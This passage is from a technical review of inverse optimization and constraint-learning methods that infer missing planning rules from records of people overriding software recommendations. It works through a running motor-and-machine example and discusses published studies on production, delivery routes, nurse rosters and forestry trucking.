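Both of these methods learn one fixed region, but an override record includes case data that change from day to day. Ren and colleagues let the region change with them. Their method takes pairs of case data d and decisions x*, with a known linear objective, and describes the feasible region as

X(d) = all points A(d)z + b(d), where z belongs to a simple fixed shape Z.

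The matrix A stretches and rotates the shape, and the vector b moves it. Both depend linearly on the case data. If Z is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions, then X(d) is a region whose corners move as demands and costs change. The analyst chooses the number of corners, and the method learns how they move.

This requires a different loss, because the ordinary suboptimality loss can favor the wrong constraint when constraints are unknown. Suppose the candidate constraint is y ≤ 1. The best plan it permits is (3, 1), which scores 11 points. The user's plan scores 14, so the loss is 11 − 14 = −3. The true constraint has a loss of 0, so minimizing the loss would select the wrong constraint because it forbids the user's plan.

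Ren and colleagues' version has two parts. The first is the *breach*, the amount by which the person's decision breaks the candidate constraints. The second is the *shortfall*, the amount by which the best permitted decision beats the person's, or zero if it doesn't. The loss is the length of the vector formed by the two. They also use decision loss, which they call "predictability loss". They proved that both losses are zero exactly when the person's decision is optimal under the candidate formulation. For the first motor override, the values are:

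| Candidate constraint | Best permitted plan | Breach | Shortfall | Predictability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| y ≤ 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| y ≤ 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ y | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new loss correctly penalizes y ≤ 1 but can't distinguish the true rule from y ≤ 2. Telling them apart requires an example of a day on which the user assembles three machines.

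The training problem multiplies the unknown A by the unknown z, so it is nonconvex. The algorithm improves A in small steps, solving for the other unknowns each time, and it can stop at a local minimum. The researchers tested it on a simulated power system with three plants and five regions, using 100 training cases and 200 test cases. They gave it the generating costs but not the plants' capacities or the transmission lines. Learned feasible regions with three, six and nine corners had average predictability losses of 3.20, 1.91 and 1.58. A learned quadratic objective with no constraints had a loss of 2.58, which was better than the three-corner region but worse than the other two. A commercial solver given 30 minutes on the same training problems had losses above 6.

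In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues gave the method the capacities and used it to find the transmission lines. Five regions have ten possible connections, so there are 1,024 possible networks. In 23.5 seconds, the method found a network with zero loss on all 100 training cases. Checking every network would have taken an estimated 45 minutes. But the network it found was wrong, with four lines instead of the actual five.

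### Fixing the form of a rule and learning its number

None of these three methods handles a general MILP with both an unknown objective and unknown constraints. *Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming* (Kitaoka, 2025) makes this problem manageable by assuming that the analyst knows the form of each constraint and lacks only a number. Such a constraint is a *template*. For example, y − x ≤ φ is a template with an unknown threshold φ, and the missing motor rule is the case φ = 0. The objective is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights.

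The method first makes every threshold as tight as the records permit. For a template of the form h(x, d) ≤ φ, it sets φ to the largest value of h among the recorded decisions. It then holds the constraints fixed and learns the weights by minimizing suboptimality loss, for which methods already exist.

This order works because tightening a constraint only removes decisions. If a recorded decision is the best in the true region and is still permitted in a smaller one, it is the best there too. After the first step, every recorded decision is therefore still optimal under the true weights. Kitaoka proved that the method eventually finds constraints and weights that reproduce every recorded decision, provided that the set of cases is finite and the decisions are exactly optimal and meet a uniqueness condition. In two scheduling problems with up to 100 variables, the learned formulations reproduced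 the recorded schedules. Kitaoka did not compare the method with a rival because there was no known rival for this setting, as far as Kitaoka knew.

The motor example illustrates this guarantee. Suppose the analyst offers three templates, x ≤ φ₁, y ≤ φ₂ and y − x ≤ φ₃. The single record (2, 2) sets the thresholds at 2, 2 and 0. The third constraint is exactly the user's rule, but the first two only reflect that day's capacity. On the day with more capacity, the user chooses (3, 3), and the thresholds become 3, 3 and 0. The first two limits loosen as conditions vary, but until a new record loosens them, the software enforces them along with the user's rule.

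The accidental limits also make the objective harder to learn. With x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 in force, (2, 2) is the best plan for any positive weights, so the second step can't learn anything about the weights from that record. Another weakness is that each threshold depends on the most extreme record. If the user once chose (1, 2) because a spare motor was in stock, φ₃ would rise to 1 permanently, and the software could plan one machine without a motor every day.

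Constraint acquisition, the tradition that Simonis's tool belongs to, also relies on forms of rule prepared in advance. Its systems compare labeled examples with a library of constraint types and keep the constraints that the examples support. Kitaoka's first step builds on related work by Kolb and colleagues (2017) and Kumar and colleagues (2019), who used tables of data to fill in the numbers in constraint templates. For a roster, a template might limit the number of shifts in each row.

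### Turning rules into rewards

Holani and colleagues, whose production and delivery studies showed how badly an objective can fit when a rule is missing, avoid the nonconvex problem differently. The analyst lists candidate rules, and the method learns how much the decision-maker seems to value following each one. Adding a rule to the formulation takes three steps.

The analyst first writes the rule as a logical statement about the decision, built from "and", "or" and "if... then". One of Holani and colleagues' examples comes from a factory with two production stages, where the scheduler uses unit D or unit E in the second stage whenever unit B runs in the first. Next comes a translation into linear inequalities. If y_B, y_D and y_E are 1 when the corresponding unit runs and 0 otherwise, the statement becomes

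y_B ≤ y_D + y_E.

Finally, the analyst adds a switch, a yes-or-no variable z that can be 1 only if the decision follows the rule. Here the inequality becomes y_B ≤ y_D + y_E + (1 − z). With z = 1 it is the original rule, and with z = 0 it always holds and so has no effect. Each switch earns a reward w in the objective, which in terms of scores is now:

maximize c·x + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... , with one term for each candidate rule.

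The rules are soft constraints, so the solver may break a rule but then loses the reward for following it. A rule with a reward of zero has no influence.

The advantage is that constraint learning becomes objective learning. The feasible region is now known and all the unknown numbers are weights in an objective, so the cutting-plane algorithm for learning objectives can estimate the rewards along with the other weights.

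In the motor example, the candidate rule is x ≥ y. On the first day, following the rule lowered the user's score by one point, so a reward above 1 for following it explains the override. On the second day, when the capacity was 13, four machines without motors would have scored 20 against the user's 14, so the reward must exceed 6. On the third day, a reward above 1 is again enough. Any reward above 6 therefore explains the user's choices on all three days with the original weights, 2 and 5.

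But the software can still break a rule when the gain from doing so exceeds the reward for following it. Suppose the learned reward for satisfying x ≥ y is 6.5, and one day the capacity is 18 and the handling limit is 6. Six machines without motors score 30, while (3, 3) scores 21 plus the reward, or 27.5, so the software recommends machines that nobody can finish. If the user never breaks the rule, the reward has to be larger than any possible gain from breaking it, but the records only include gains that the user has already turned down. An analyst who recognizes x ≥ y as a physical requirement should replace the reward with an ordinary constraint.

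Soft rules better describe habits that people drop under pressure. Holani and colleagues simulated a planner who assigned five workers to ten time periods and kept one of them off the last five periods, but only when demand was low. The analyst knew that some workers disliked late shifts, but not which workers or when the planner stopped accommodating them. Each worker had one candidate rule, with a reward that could change with demand. The learned rewards followed the general pattern of the true ones, although their sizes were somewhat off.

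Their production study used a strict rule that limited each facility to five products. The analyst's list contained every limit from 1 to 15 for each of the three facilities, or 45 candidate rules. The method gave the five-product limit a large weight at all three facilities. The error on new cases was less than 0.005, meaning that the differences between predicted and actual production times added up to less than 0.5% of the time available. It stayed low when the researchers repeated the study with other limits, including tight ones. These are good results, but the simulated planner made no mistakes and the correct rule was on the list.

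### Candidate rules from real delivery routes

The Amazon study is a harder test, because the decisions came from real drivers and nobody knew the correct rules. Amazon divides its delivery areas into zones with four-part codes such as P-12.3C. Earlier analyses of the data had shown that drivers group their stops by zone. Holani and colleagues used candidate rules that rewarded a driver for moving between zones whose codes share certain parts, and learned from the training routes which parts mattered.

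They compared the candidates by the total loss across 17 depots. Four rules each required three of the four parts to match. The rule that ignored only the digit after the point had a loss of 147.1, while the other three had losses between 160 and 161. They kept the best rule and tested broader groupings on top of it. The best of these required only the letter and the first number to match, and reduced the loss to 144.4. It was the best choice at 15 of the 17 depots. A third level of grouping reduced the loss by less than 0.1, so they left it out.

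The test routes supported that decision (lower scores are better):

| What the formulation includes | Score on test routes |
|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.0633 |
| Distance and one level of grouping | 0.0593 |
| Distance and two levels of grouping | 0.0573 |
| Distance and three levels of grouping | 0.0576 |
| Learned travel costs, no grouping | 0.0571 |
| Learned travel costs and two levels of grouping | 0.0533 |

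Two grouping rules, with two rewards to learn for each depot, worked about as well as learning a separate travel cost for every pair of zones. Combining the rules and the costs worked better than using either alone, so they captured different parts of the drivers' behavior. The predicted routes also had a more realistic structure. With both grouping rules, they crossed between the smaller groups 94% to 98% as often as the drivers did, and between the larger groups 96% to nearly 100% as often.

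This is the strongest evidence for any method described here, because it comes from thousands of human decisions and a separate test set. The third grouping level slightly improved the fit to the training routes but slightly worsened the predictions, so a reduction in training loss is not enough reason to keep a rule.

The method can only weigh rules that an analyst has already listed. It could learn that drivers care about groups of zones because the researchers had seen the pattern and written several versions of it as rules. In the motor example, the analyst would have to propose x ≥ y before the method could give it a reward, and an analyst who thought of that rule could ask the user about it directly.

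A computer can generate simple candidate rules automatically, but the list grows quickly. With 15 products, there are 210 rules of the form "make at least as much of this product as of that one" and 1,365 of the form "if you make this product, also make one of these two". Each candidate adds at least one yes-or-no variable to a problem that the solver must solve repeatedly, and increases the risk that a rule fits the records by accident. Even a long list would miss a rule that depends on a quantity nobody has defined, such as whether a route counts as long. *Template* methods like Kitaoka's have the same limitation. The main alternative, which *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2025) proposes, is to train a general predictor, such as a decision tree, and place it inside the formulation, so that nobody has to write the rule first.

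## How models that predict the override are built into the software

A trained predictor can replace a condition that nobody knows how to write. *Optimization with constraint learning* (Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog, 2024), a survey of such methods, gives the example of food baskets that the World Food Programme delivers. Nutritional requirements are easy to write as inequalities, but there is no formula for whether people will like the food. An analyst can train a predictor on baskets that people have scored and require the predicted score to be at least some minimum. The predictor's equations become part of the formulation, and the solver looks for the cheapest basket that satisfies all the constraints.

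Override records contain only the recommended plan and the executed one, with no scores, so the predictor has to learn how people change a plan.

### Penalizing plans that people would change

Hewitt and Frejinger's method, as Bayani and colleagues restate it, has three steps:

1. Keep the vendor's general formulation.
2. Train a predictor on past pairs of plans. The input is the recommended plan x⁰ and the output is the executed plan x*, with a separate equation for each decision variable.
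3. Add the predictor to the formulation, with a penalty for any difference between the plan and the prediction.

The result is the *adapted optimization problem*, or AOP. If fᵢ(z) is the predicted value of variable i when the plan is z, the AOP is:

maximize c·z − λ(|z₁ − f₁(z)| + ... + |zₙ − fₙ(z)|), subject to z ∈ X(d).

The objective weights c and the feasible region X(d) come from the software itself. Hewitt and Frejinger use linear regression, so each fᵢ(z) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the quantities in the plan. The absolute values aren't linear, so the model replaces each one with an extra variable δᵢ that must be at least zᵢ − fᵢ(z) and at least fᵢ(z) − zᵢ. Because each unit of δᵢ adds a penalty of λ, the solver makes δᵢ equal to the absolute difference.

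In the AOP, the predictor takes as input the plan the solver is considering, rather than the original recommendation. A plan has no penalty if people are predicted to leave it unchanged. The weight λ sets how much of the original objective the software will give up to get closer to such a plan. At λ = 0, it makes the original recommendation.

The method appeals to vendors because all customers can share one code base, with each customer's rules stored as learned coefficients. Hewitt and Frejinger tested it on synthetic data from several classical planning problems, and the adapted formulations regularly produced good plans. Some of the hidden rules had the form xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, like the motor rule.

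The motor example shows how much depends on λ. Suppose there are four records with different capacities and handling limits. The software recommended three, four, five and six machines, always without motors, and the user changed these plans to (2, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 3). A least-squares regression on these records predicts the same number of motors as machines, 0.7 + 0.4 × (machines in the plan). With this predictor, the AOP recommends:

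| λ | Capacity 10, limit 4 | Capacity 13, limit 4 | Capacity 15, limit 6 | Capacity 18, limit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, 6) |
| 1.75 | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| 5 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) |
| 20 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| User's choice | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

No value of λ reproduces all four choices. The regression's training data had no recommendations with motors, so its predictions don't depend on the number of motors in a plan. It predicts that the user would change both (0, 3) and (3, 3) to 1.9 of each. A large λ leads to (1, 1), the plan closest to its own predicted override, even when there is capacity for three times as much. Bouscary and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used AOP methods as a baseline for TACIT, where raising the penalty made more plans feasible but fewer of them near-optimal.

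Fajemisin and colleagues describe safeguarding embedded predictors by keeping the solver within the region where training examples are dense. This would backfire here because the training inputs are the plans that the user rejected.

### Decision trees for if-then rules

Bayani and colleagues replaced the regression with a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the plan and makes a prediction at the end of each branch, called a leaf. One of their test rules is that a nurse who works a night shift doesn't work the next morning. Let n be 1 if the nurse works tonight and m be 1 if the nurse works tomorrow morning. A tree that predicts tomorrow morning's shift needs three leaves:

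- Leaf A: the nurse works tonight, so the prediction is no morning shift.
- Leaf B: the nurse is off tonight and has a morning shift in the plan, so the prediction is a morning shift.
- Leaf C: the plan has neither shift, so the prediction is no morning shift.

To put the tree into a MILP, the analyst gives each leaf a yes-or-no variable and requires exactly one of them to be 1. Further inequalities allow a leaf only if the plan matches its description:

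a + b + c = 1, n ≥ a, n ≤ 1 − b, n ≤ 1 − c, m ≥ b, m ≤ 1 − c.

The variables for the three leaves are a, b and c, and the predicted value of m is b. A roster with both shifts forces a to be 1, so the prediction is 0 while m is 1, and the roster incurs a penalty of λ. The other three combinations have no penalty.

A regression can only approximate this rule. If all four combinations of n and m are equally common among the recommended rosters, the best linear prediction is 0.25 + 0.5m − 0.5n. This prediction differs from m by 0.75 when the roster breaks the rule, and still by 0.25 when the roster follows it.

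The researchers first compared the methods on two versions of a knapsack problem, where the goal is to load a container with the most profitable mix of products. Only one version allows fractions of a product. They generated 500 cases with 15 products and 500 with 50, and used 80% for training.

They also simulated the overrides by editing the optimal plans to fit hidden rules. If the rule was to load at least as much of product 1 as of product 2, they raised the amount of product 1 where necessary. They did this even if the container then overflowed, so some of the plans treated as executed could not have been carried out.

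The table shows the share of test cases in which the recommended plan followed the hidden rules. The figure in parentheses is the average profit lost compared with a formulation that contains the rules explicitly, counting only cases in which the plan followed them. The sparse regression is an *elastic net*, which sets many coefficients to zero.

| Products and hidden rules | Original software | Plain regression | Sparse regression | Tree |
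|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional, one comparison of two products | 81% | 92% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 82% (0%) |
| Fractional, ten comparisons | 7% | 27% (10%) | 100% (6%) | 7% (0%) |
| Whole, no two consecutive products together | 23% | 100% (15%) | 100% (8%) | 100% (0%) |
| Whole, six if-then rules | 52% | 96% (29%) | 98% (27%) | 100% (12%) |

Trees were the best models when products had to be loaded whole and almost useless when fractions were allowed, probably because each test in these trees involves a single variable. If products are either loaded or not, two tests are enough to check whether product 2 is on board without product 1. With fractions, a tree can't directly test whether one amount exceeds another, so it has to approximate the comparison with many small steps.

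These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported each method's performance at the λ that gave the highest satisfaction. A company would have to choose λ before seeing the new cases.

The second problem was to roster 6 nurses over 10 days or 7 nurses over 12 days, with as little understaffing and overstaffing as possible. There were 200 planning periods. The nurses were interchangeable, so each nurse's schedule counted as a separate training example.

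The regressions and the tree all produced rosters that followed the hidden rules in every test case, but the regressions had serious drawbacks. In one test, nurses could not work a morning or afternoon shift after a night shift, a rule the original software followed in only 15% of cases. Compared with a formulation that had the rule written in, the sparse regression left about 13 more of the 54 required shifts unfilled, while the tree left no additional shifts unfilled. The tree also took less than 20 seconds per roster, while the researchers stopped some of the regression problems after ten minutes because they were so slow.

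The nurse problem may have been easy for trees, though. A λ as small as 0.1 could be enough, while an unfilled shift carried a penalty of at least 1, so breaking a rule to fill a shift would have improved the objective. This suggests that the rules rarely conflicted with staffing needs and that the original rosters broke them mostly by chance.

### Three predictors for log trucks

Abdellaoui and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger problem, using the Canadian forestry company's weekly plans and the overrides they had simulated with the planners' rules. They trained on 150 weeks and tested on 20 later weeks, when the company had 36 to 88 trucks available. Each yes-or-no variable represents one truck making one movement on one day.

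They used a linear regression, a decision tree and a *graph neural network*, a predictor that accounts for how the movements connect. The network first computes eight numbers for each movement from the truck, the time, the two locations and whether the movement is in the recommended plan. It updates these numbers twice, each time combining them with the totals for neighboring movements, meaning those by the same truck on the same day that share a location. It then estimates the probability that the movement will be in the executed plan.

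A neural network isn't linear, but most of this one consists of sums, with negative results set to zero. For each sum, a yes-or-no variable can represent whether the result is kept or set to zero. The last step uses an S-shaped curve, which the researchers replaced with 16 straight segments, introducing an error below 0.005.

Different rules may suit different predictors, and nobody knows in advance which rules are missing. The researchers therefore put all three predictors into one MILP and, for each movement, used the prediction farthest from 0.5. They call this *stacking*. All four versions followed the hidden rules in every test week, so the comparison rests on the extra cost relative to a formulation that contains the rules:

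| Hidden rule | Regression | Tree | Graph network | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain trucks can't visit one forest block | 0.63% | 0.68% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| One home base can't send trucks to certain blocks | 0.61% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| Certain trucks can't visit two groups of blocks on the same day | 3.39% | 4.11% | 3.39% | 1.33% |
| Certain mills take no deliveries after a set hour | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
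| Only one of two mill groups can receive wood in the morning | 0.43% | 0.77% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| All five rules | 2.44% | 1.82% | 2.34% | 1.64% |

Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute the perfect satisfaction rate to the penalty. Raising λ doesn't guarantee that rate for every predictor that is better than random, although they argue that a large enough λ would. In Bayani and colleagues' test with ten comparisons, the tree followed the rules in only 7% of cases even at its best λ.

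Stacking matched or beat every individual predictor, but a confident prediction is not necessarily accurate. For the first rule in the table, the stacked model relied almost entirely on the tree and the regression, although the graph network was much better than either on its own. The stacked model still did as well as the graph network.

The researchers also offer a proof that stacking can't do worse than the best single predictor. The proof has a gap, because it assigns the best predictor to every movement, whereas the stacking rule allows a predictor only where it is the most confident. Even a complete proof would apply only to the sum of cost and penalty, which can fall while the cost itself rises.

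The company's planners reviewed the resulting plans and confirmed they were valid. The planners had been spending one to two hours a day adjusting routes by hand. A pilot is in preparation, so nobody has yet measured how much of that time the system would save.

### Larger formulations that are harder to read

*Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* notes that a single learned outcome can require several constraints and auxiliary variables. The forestry system needs these for every movement. Per movement, the regression adds only two variables and three constraints, while the stacked version adds 21 yes-or-no variables, 21 other variables and 91 constraints if the tree has ten leaves.

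Solving time grew much less than the size of the formulation. With all five rules applied, the average was 10.2 minutes for the original software, 10.8 with the regression, 12.6 with the tree, 15.1 with the graph network and 17.4 with all three. One reason is that a solver first estimates the best possible cost by allowing fractional decisions, and it searches less when this estimate is more accurate. The estimate was 6.1% away from the true optimum on average in the original formulation, and the penalties reduced the difference to about 2%.

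The loss of readability is harder to avoid. The nurse rule can be written explicitly as n + m ≤ 1, but the tree needs three leaf variables and six conditions to express it, not counting the penalty the analyst adds. Bouscary and colleagues object that the variables and constraints in such formulations have no real-world meaning, so a planner can't confirm or correct them. For instance, a planner couldn't see the rule x ≥ y in the equation "motors = 0.7 + 0.4 × machines", or remove the rule by deleting a single line if it expired.

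Fajemisin and colleagues rate linear models as the easiest to explain, then trees, then neural networks. For if-then rules, however, a tree is easier to read than a regression. The branch "works tonight, so no morning shift" is the rule itself, but the rule is hard to see in the regression formula 0.25 + 0.5m − 0.5n. A regression also has a separate equation for every decision variable. With 50 products, there are up to 2,500 coefficients, and even the sparse regression in the ten-comparison test kept about 9% of them, or roughly 225. Trees lose this advantage for comparisons between fractional amounts, because they need so many questions.

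### A correction that an exact prediction rule can't make

Bouscary and colleagues also prove that one version of this approach can't correct certain errors, however good the predictor is. In their example, a single decision x can be −1, 0 or 1. It could represent whether a company moves a truckload from one warehouse to another (1), moves it in the opposite direction (−1) or leaves it where it is (0). The number d varies from day to day and makes one direction cheaper than the other. Every trip also has a fixed cost of 1. The true problem is therefore to minimize dx + |x|, but the initial formulation omits the fixed cost and minimizes dx.

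| d | True cost of x = −1 | True cost of x = 0 | True cost of x = 1 | Correct decision | Initial formulation's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Any, since all tie |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the analyst keeps the objective dx, requires the decision to equal its own prediction, x = f(x), and adds any other constraints on x. These conditions only determine which of the three values are permitted. The correct decisions at d = −2 and d = 2 are 1 and −1 respectively, so both values must be permitted. But at d = 0 every permitted decision scores zero, so −1 and 1 are both optimal, although only 0 is correct.

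The problem also occurs without ties. At d = 0.5, staying put is still correct, but the corrected formulation would choose −1 because −1 scores −0.5. No predictor or constraint can fix this without also forbidding a decision that is right on another day. Adding the missing cost to the objective fixes it, but in a MILP this requires auxiliary variables. Bouscary and colleagues write x as y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or 1, and add y₁ + y₂ to the cost.

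The theorem covers only the version with strict equality, x = f(x), and only if the predictor and the added constraints stay the same from day to day. If they depended on d, they could permit a different decision each day, and the argument would fail. The forestry system's graph network does depend on d, since it uses each week's graph of possible movements as an input.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover the penalty that all three implementations use, and with a penalty the method can solve this example. Suppose d is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. The initial formulation always recommends a trip, and the user cancels it whenever d is between −1 and 1, which is half the time. A linear regression on these overrides learns f(x) = x/2. With λ = 2, the penalty is 2 × |x − x/2| = |x|, which is the missing cost.

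## Why a few overrides do not determine the rule

The warehouse example works because the overrides cover every value of d from −2 to 2. Real records are much sparser, and a method can reproduce all of them and still learn the wrong rule. Sometimes several formulations explain the records equally well, so the records don't determine which is true (*non-identifiability*). A method may also learn a formulation that fits accidents of the recorded cases and predicts new ones badly (*overfitting*), or the true rule may lie outside the formulations the method can express (*misspecification*). More records of the same kind usually reduce overfitting. Resolving non-identifiability requires different kinds of cases, and no amount of data fixes misspecification.

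### Three overrides of the motor plan

The override from (0, 3) to (2, 2) fits the rule x ≥ y, but it also fits a cap of two machines, y ≤ 2, or the objective 4x + 5y in place of 2x + 5y. An analyst can tell these apart only on days when they lead to different plans. Suppose the next two overrides come on busier days, one with a capacity of 20 and the other with a capacity of 12, both with a handling limit of 8.

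| Explanation | Limits 10 and 4 | Limits 20 and 8 | Limits 12 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | (0, 3) | (1, 6) | (0, 4) |
| x ≥ y, the user's rule | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 2) |
| y ≤ 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Objective 4x + 5y | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (6, 0) |

The 20-and-8 day rules out the cap, and the 12-and-8 day rules out 4x + 5y. An analyst with data from only one of these days could not have ruled out both.

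A different objective, 2x + 3y, also fits the user's plans on all three days. The plans score 10, 20 and 12 under it, and no feasible plan scores higher on the same day. Only multiples of this objective fit all three days as well. On the 12-and-8 day, (3, 2) scores at least as much as (0, 4) only if a machine is worth at most 1.5 motors, and at least as much as (6, 0) only if a machine is worth at least 1.5 motors.

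But under 2x + 3y, (1, 6) also scores 20 on the 20-and-8 day, and (0, 4) also scores 12 on the 12-and-8 day. The user rejected both plans, and a solver could recommend them again. The suboptimality loss is zero on all three days, so a method that minimizes only that loss would accept 2x + 3y as a perfect explanation. Bouscary and colleagues assume that a person overrides a plan only if it is strictly worse than the replacement, which rules out 2x + 3y and every other explanation that changes only the weights on x and y.

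Fatemi and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem with ties. An expert picks two numbers between −1 and 1. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the situation. An objective that counts only the first number makes all of the expert's choices optimal, in both old and new cases, but it gives no information about the second number.

Three overrides still do not determine the constraint. At least two other constraints fit all three days and exclude all three rejected plans. One is 2x − y ≥ 2, which Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's separation distance selects after the first override. Another limits the number of machines to a fifth of the capacity, and it fits because a machine and its motor together use five units of capacity.

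Ruling these out requires observing two more kinds of day. On a slow day with limits of 5 and 2, the software recommends (1, 1) and the user accepts it, but 2x − y ≥ 2 would have forbidden that plan. On a day with limits of 20 and 6, the user would choose (3, 3), while the capacity rule leads to four machines and only two motors. The user overrides nothing on the slow day, so an analyst who kept only the overrides would lose the evidence against 2x − y ≥ 2.

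The variety of the records matters more than their number. For linear programs, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* proves that the set of objectives that make a given corner of the feasible region optimal depends only on the corner. If the limits never change, a year of identical overrides narrows the set of possible objectives no further than the first one did. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that when the settings vary and the person's objective stays the same, each new setting can shrink the set of objectives that fit but never enlarge it.

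The same paper notes that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidate rules give the same result in the case at hand. For example, x ≥ y and the capacity rule give the same plan whenever the handling limit leaves room for one motor per machine. A factory could use the wrong rule for years and notice only when handling became the bottleneck.

### When the true rule is not among the candidates

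An analyst who considers only new weights for x and y can't find the user's rule, because the rule is a constraint. The suboptimality loss doesn't reveal this misspecification, because it is zero on these three days. The analyst would conclude that a machine is worth exactly 1.5 motors.

Learned weights can be just as misleading in larger problems. In the production study by Holani and colleagues, leaving out the five-product limit made all three learned weights 1.00, although the planner cared only about total return. The researchers attribute this to inverse optimization producing a nearly flat objective. An objective that strongly favors some plans produces a large loss whenever the planner chooses a different one, so when no objective can explain the plans, one with weak preferences fits best.

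Adding candidate limits to the formulation solved the problem, but it also enlarged the family of possible formulations. A larger family contains more formulations that fit the records, so reducing misspecification this way makes non-identifiability and overfitting worse.

### Constraints with too much freedom

A linear constraint on 20 products has 20 coefficients and a limit. If the records contain ten overrides, the constraint has to permit the ten plans that people chose and exclude the ten machine-generated plans they replaced. One linear inequality in 20 variables can separate any 20 plans into any two groups, unless some of the plans are combinations of the others. A single rule would therefore fit the ten overrides even if they had ten unrelated causes.

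Bouscary and colleagues ran into two versions of this problem when they searched for *cuts*. A cut is a linear inequality that every decision chosen by the user satisfies and that excludes at least one plan the current formulation would recommend. In one test, the hidden rule was that a computing system could serve request 0 only if it also served every other request. With zᵢ equal to 1 if the system serves request i, the rule is z₀ ≤ zᵢ for every other i. The search returned:

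0.9999z₀ − 0.0001z₁ − 0.0001z₂ − 0.9996z₃ − 0.0001z₄ ≤ 0.

This is correct for yes-or-no variables. If z₀ is 1, the other terms add up to −0.9999 only when the system serves all four of the other requests. But a reader would be unlikely to recognize the rule from these coefficients, and the inequality would not cover a sixth request.

In another test, two particular employees could never work on the same day. The search found only that they could not both work on day 7. This cut is easy to read and correct, but it leaves every other day unrestricted. Formulations with such raw cuts produced no near-optimal decisions on the test cases for this rule. The search rewards a cut for excluding recorded bad recommendations, so a cut gained nothing by covering days on which the recorded recommendations didn't break the rule. Across all of the paper's tests, formulations repaired with cuts alone fit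 every training case in 33% of runs but worked on every test case in only 15%.

### Penalizing long rules

The usual defense against overfitting is to prefer simple rules. Bouscary and colleagues give each possible cut a score:

score = share of cases in which the cut excludes the bad recommendation − ρ × number of nonzero coefficients.

ρ is the penalty on each term. The search starts with ρ at 128, a penalty too large for any cut to overcome, and repeatedly halves it. It finds the best cut at each value, which produces a range of cuts from simple to complicated.

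On the three motor days, x ≥ y scores 1 − 2ρ because it has two terms. The constraint 2x − y ≥ 2 has three terms, counting the limit, and scores 1 − 3ρ, so the penalty correctly favors x ≥ y. But the capacity rule also has two terms, one for machines and one for capacity, so it ties with x ≥ y. After the first override alone, y ≤ 2 also ties with x ≥ y.

A small bonus for excluding plans by a wider margin breaks such ties. If no coefficient may exceed 1, the bonus happens to favor x ≥ y here. But the margin depends on the units in which the company counts its products and does not show why the user objected.

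Some true rules are long, and a sparsity penalty counts against them. Suppose a factory limits the combined output of 20 products, and each product's coefficient counts as a separate term. At ρ = 0.05, the penalty for the coefficients alone is a full point, which is the most a cut can score by excluding every bad recommendation. The search would then select a fragment of the rule that happened to cover most of the recorded cases, or no rule at all. A sparsity penalty can't fix the day-7 cut either, because that cut is already short and each additional day would make it longer.

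Penalties on the size of the weights play a similar role when the unknown is an objective. Holani and colleagues used one in their staffing study, and the learned rewards followed the right pattern but had the wrong sizes. They attribute the wrong sizes to the penalty, which selects the smallest weights that explain the decisions. An analyst can also penalize distance from a prior estimate, but a mistaken estimate then distorts the result.

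### Choosing weights away from the boundary

If many objectives fit, an analyst still has to pick one for the software to use. An objective at the edge of the permitted set produces ties, and a small change in the data would rule it out. In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani (2025) propose using the *incenter*, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the boundary of the permitted set.

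To find it, they look for the shortest weight vector c that satisfies

c·x* − c·z ≥ ‖x* − z‖ for every feasible alternative z.

The person's plan must score higher than every alternative, and by a larger margin if the alternative is very different. After the first motor override, the ratio of a machine's value to a motor's can be anywhere from 1 to 2. The incenter of this range is about 2x + 2.77y, a ratio of 1.39. Under this objective, (2, 2) scores strictly higher than all its alternatives.

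An older proposal, the *circumcenter*, minimizes the largest angle to any objective that fits the records. It protects the analyst against the worst possible true objective rather than against errors in the records, as the incenter does. Scroccaro and colleagues proved that an essential step in finding the circumcenter is NP-hard in general. The incenter can be found by solving a convex problem, although that problem has one inequality for every alternative.

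One study compared seven methods on simulated problems with six yes-or-no variables, training on up to 100 decisions and testing on another 100. The incenter and two more elaborate variants clearly outperformed the rest, including the circumcenter and the standard cutting-plane method. The incenter took 98 seconds in total, the two variants took 915 and 1,345, and the cutting-plane method took 206. Fatemi and colleagues also found that the incenter predicted best in their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 unknown weights.

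Records that contradict each other leave no permitted set and so no center. For this situation, Scroccaro and colleagues allow violations of the inequalities at a price, which gives them the *augmented suboptimality loss*:

loss = the largest value of c·z − c·x* + ‖x* − z‖ over all feasible z.

The method minimizes the average of this loss plus a penalty on the size of c. It outperformed the ordinary suboptimality loss when the simulated expert's weights varied randomly between decisions. The analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty, usually by holding back some records for testing, which is hard to do with only a few overrides.

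The quality of a central choice is limited by the set it comes from. The objective 2x + 2.77y correctly recommends (4, 4) on the 20-and-8 day, but it recommends six motors and no machines on the 12-and-8 day.

### Keeping several answers

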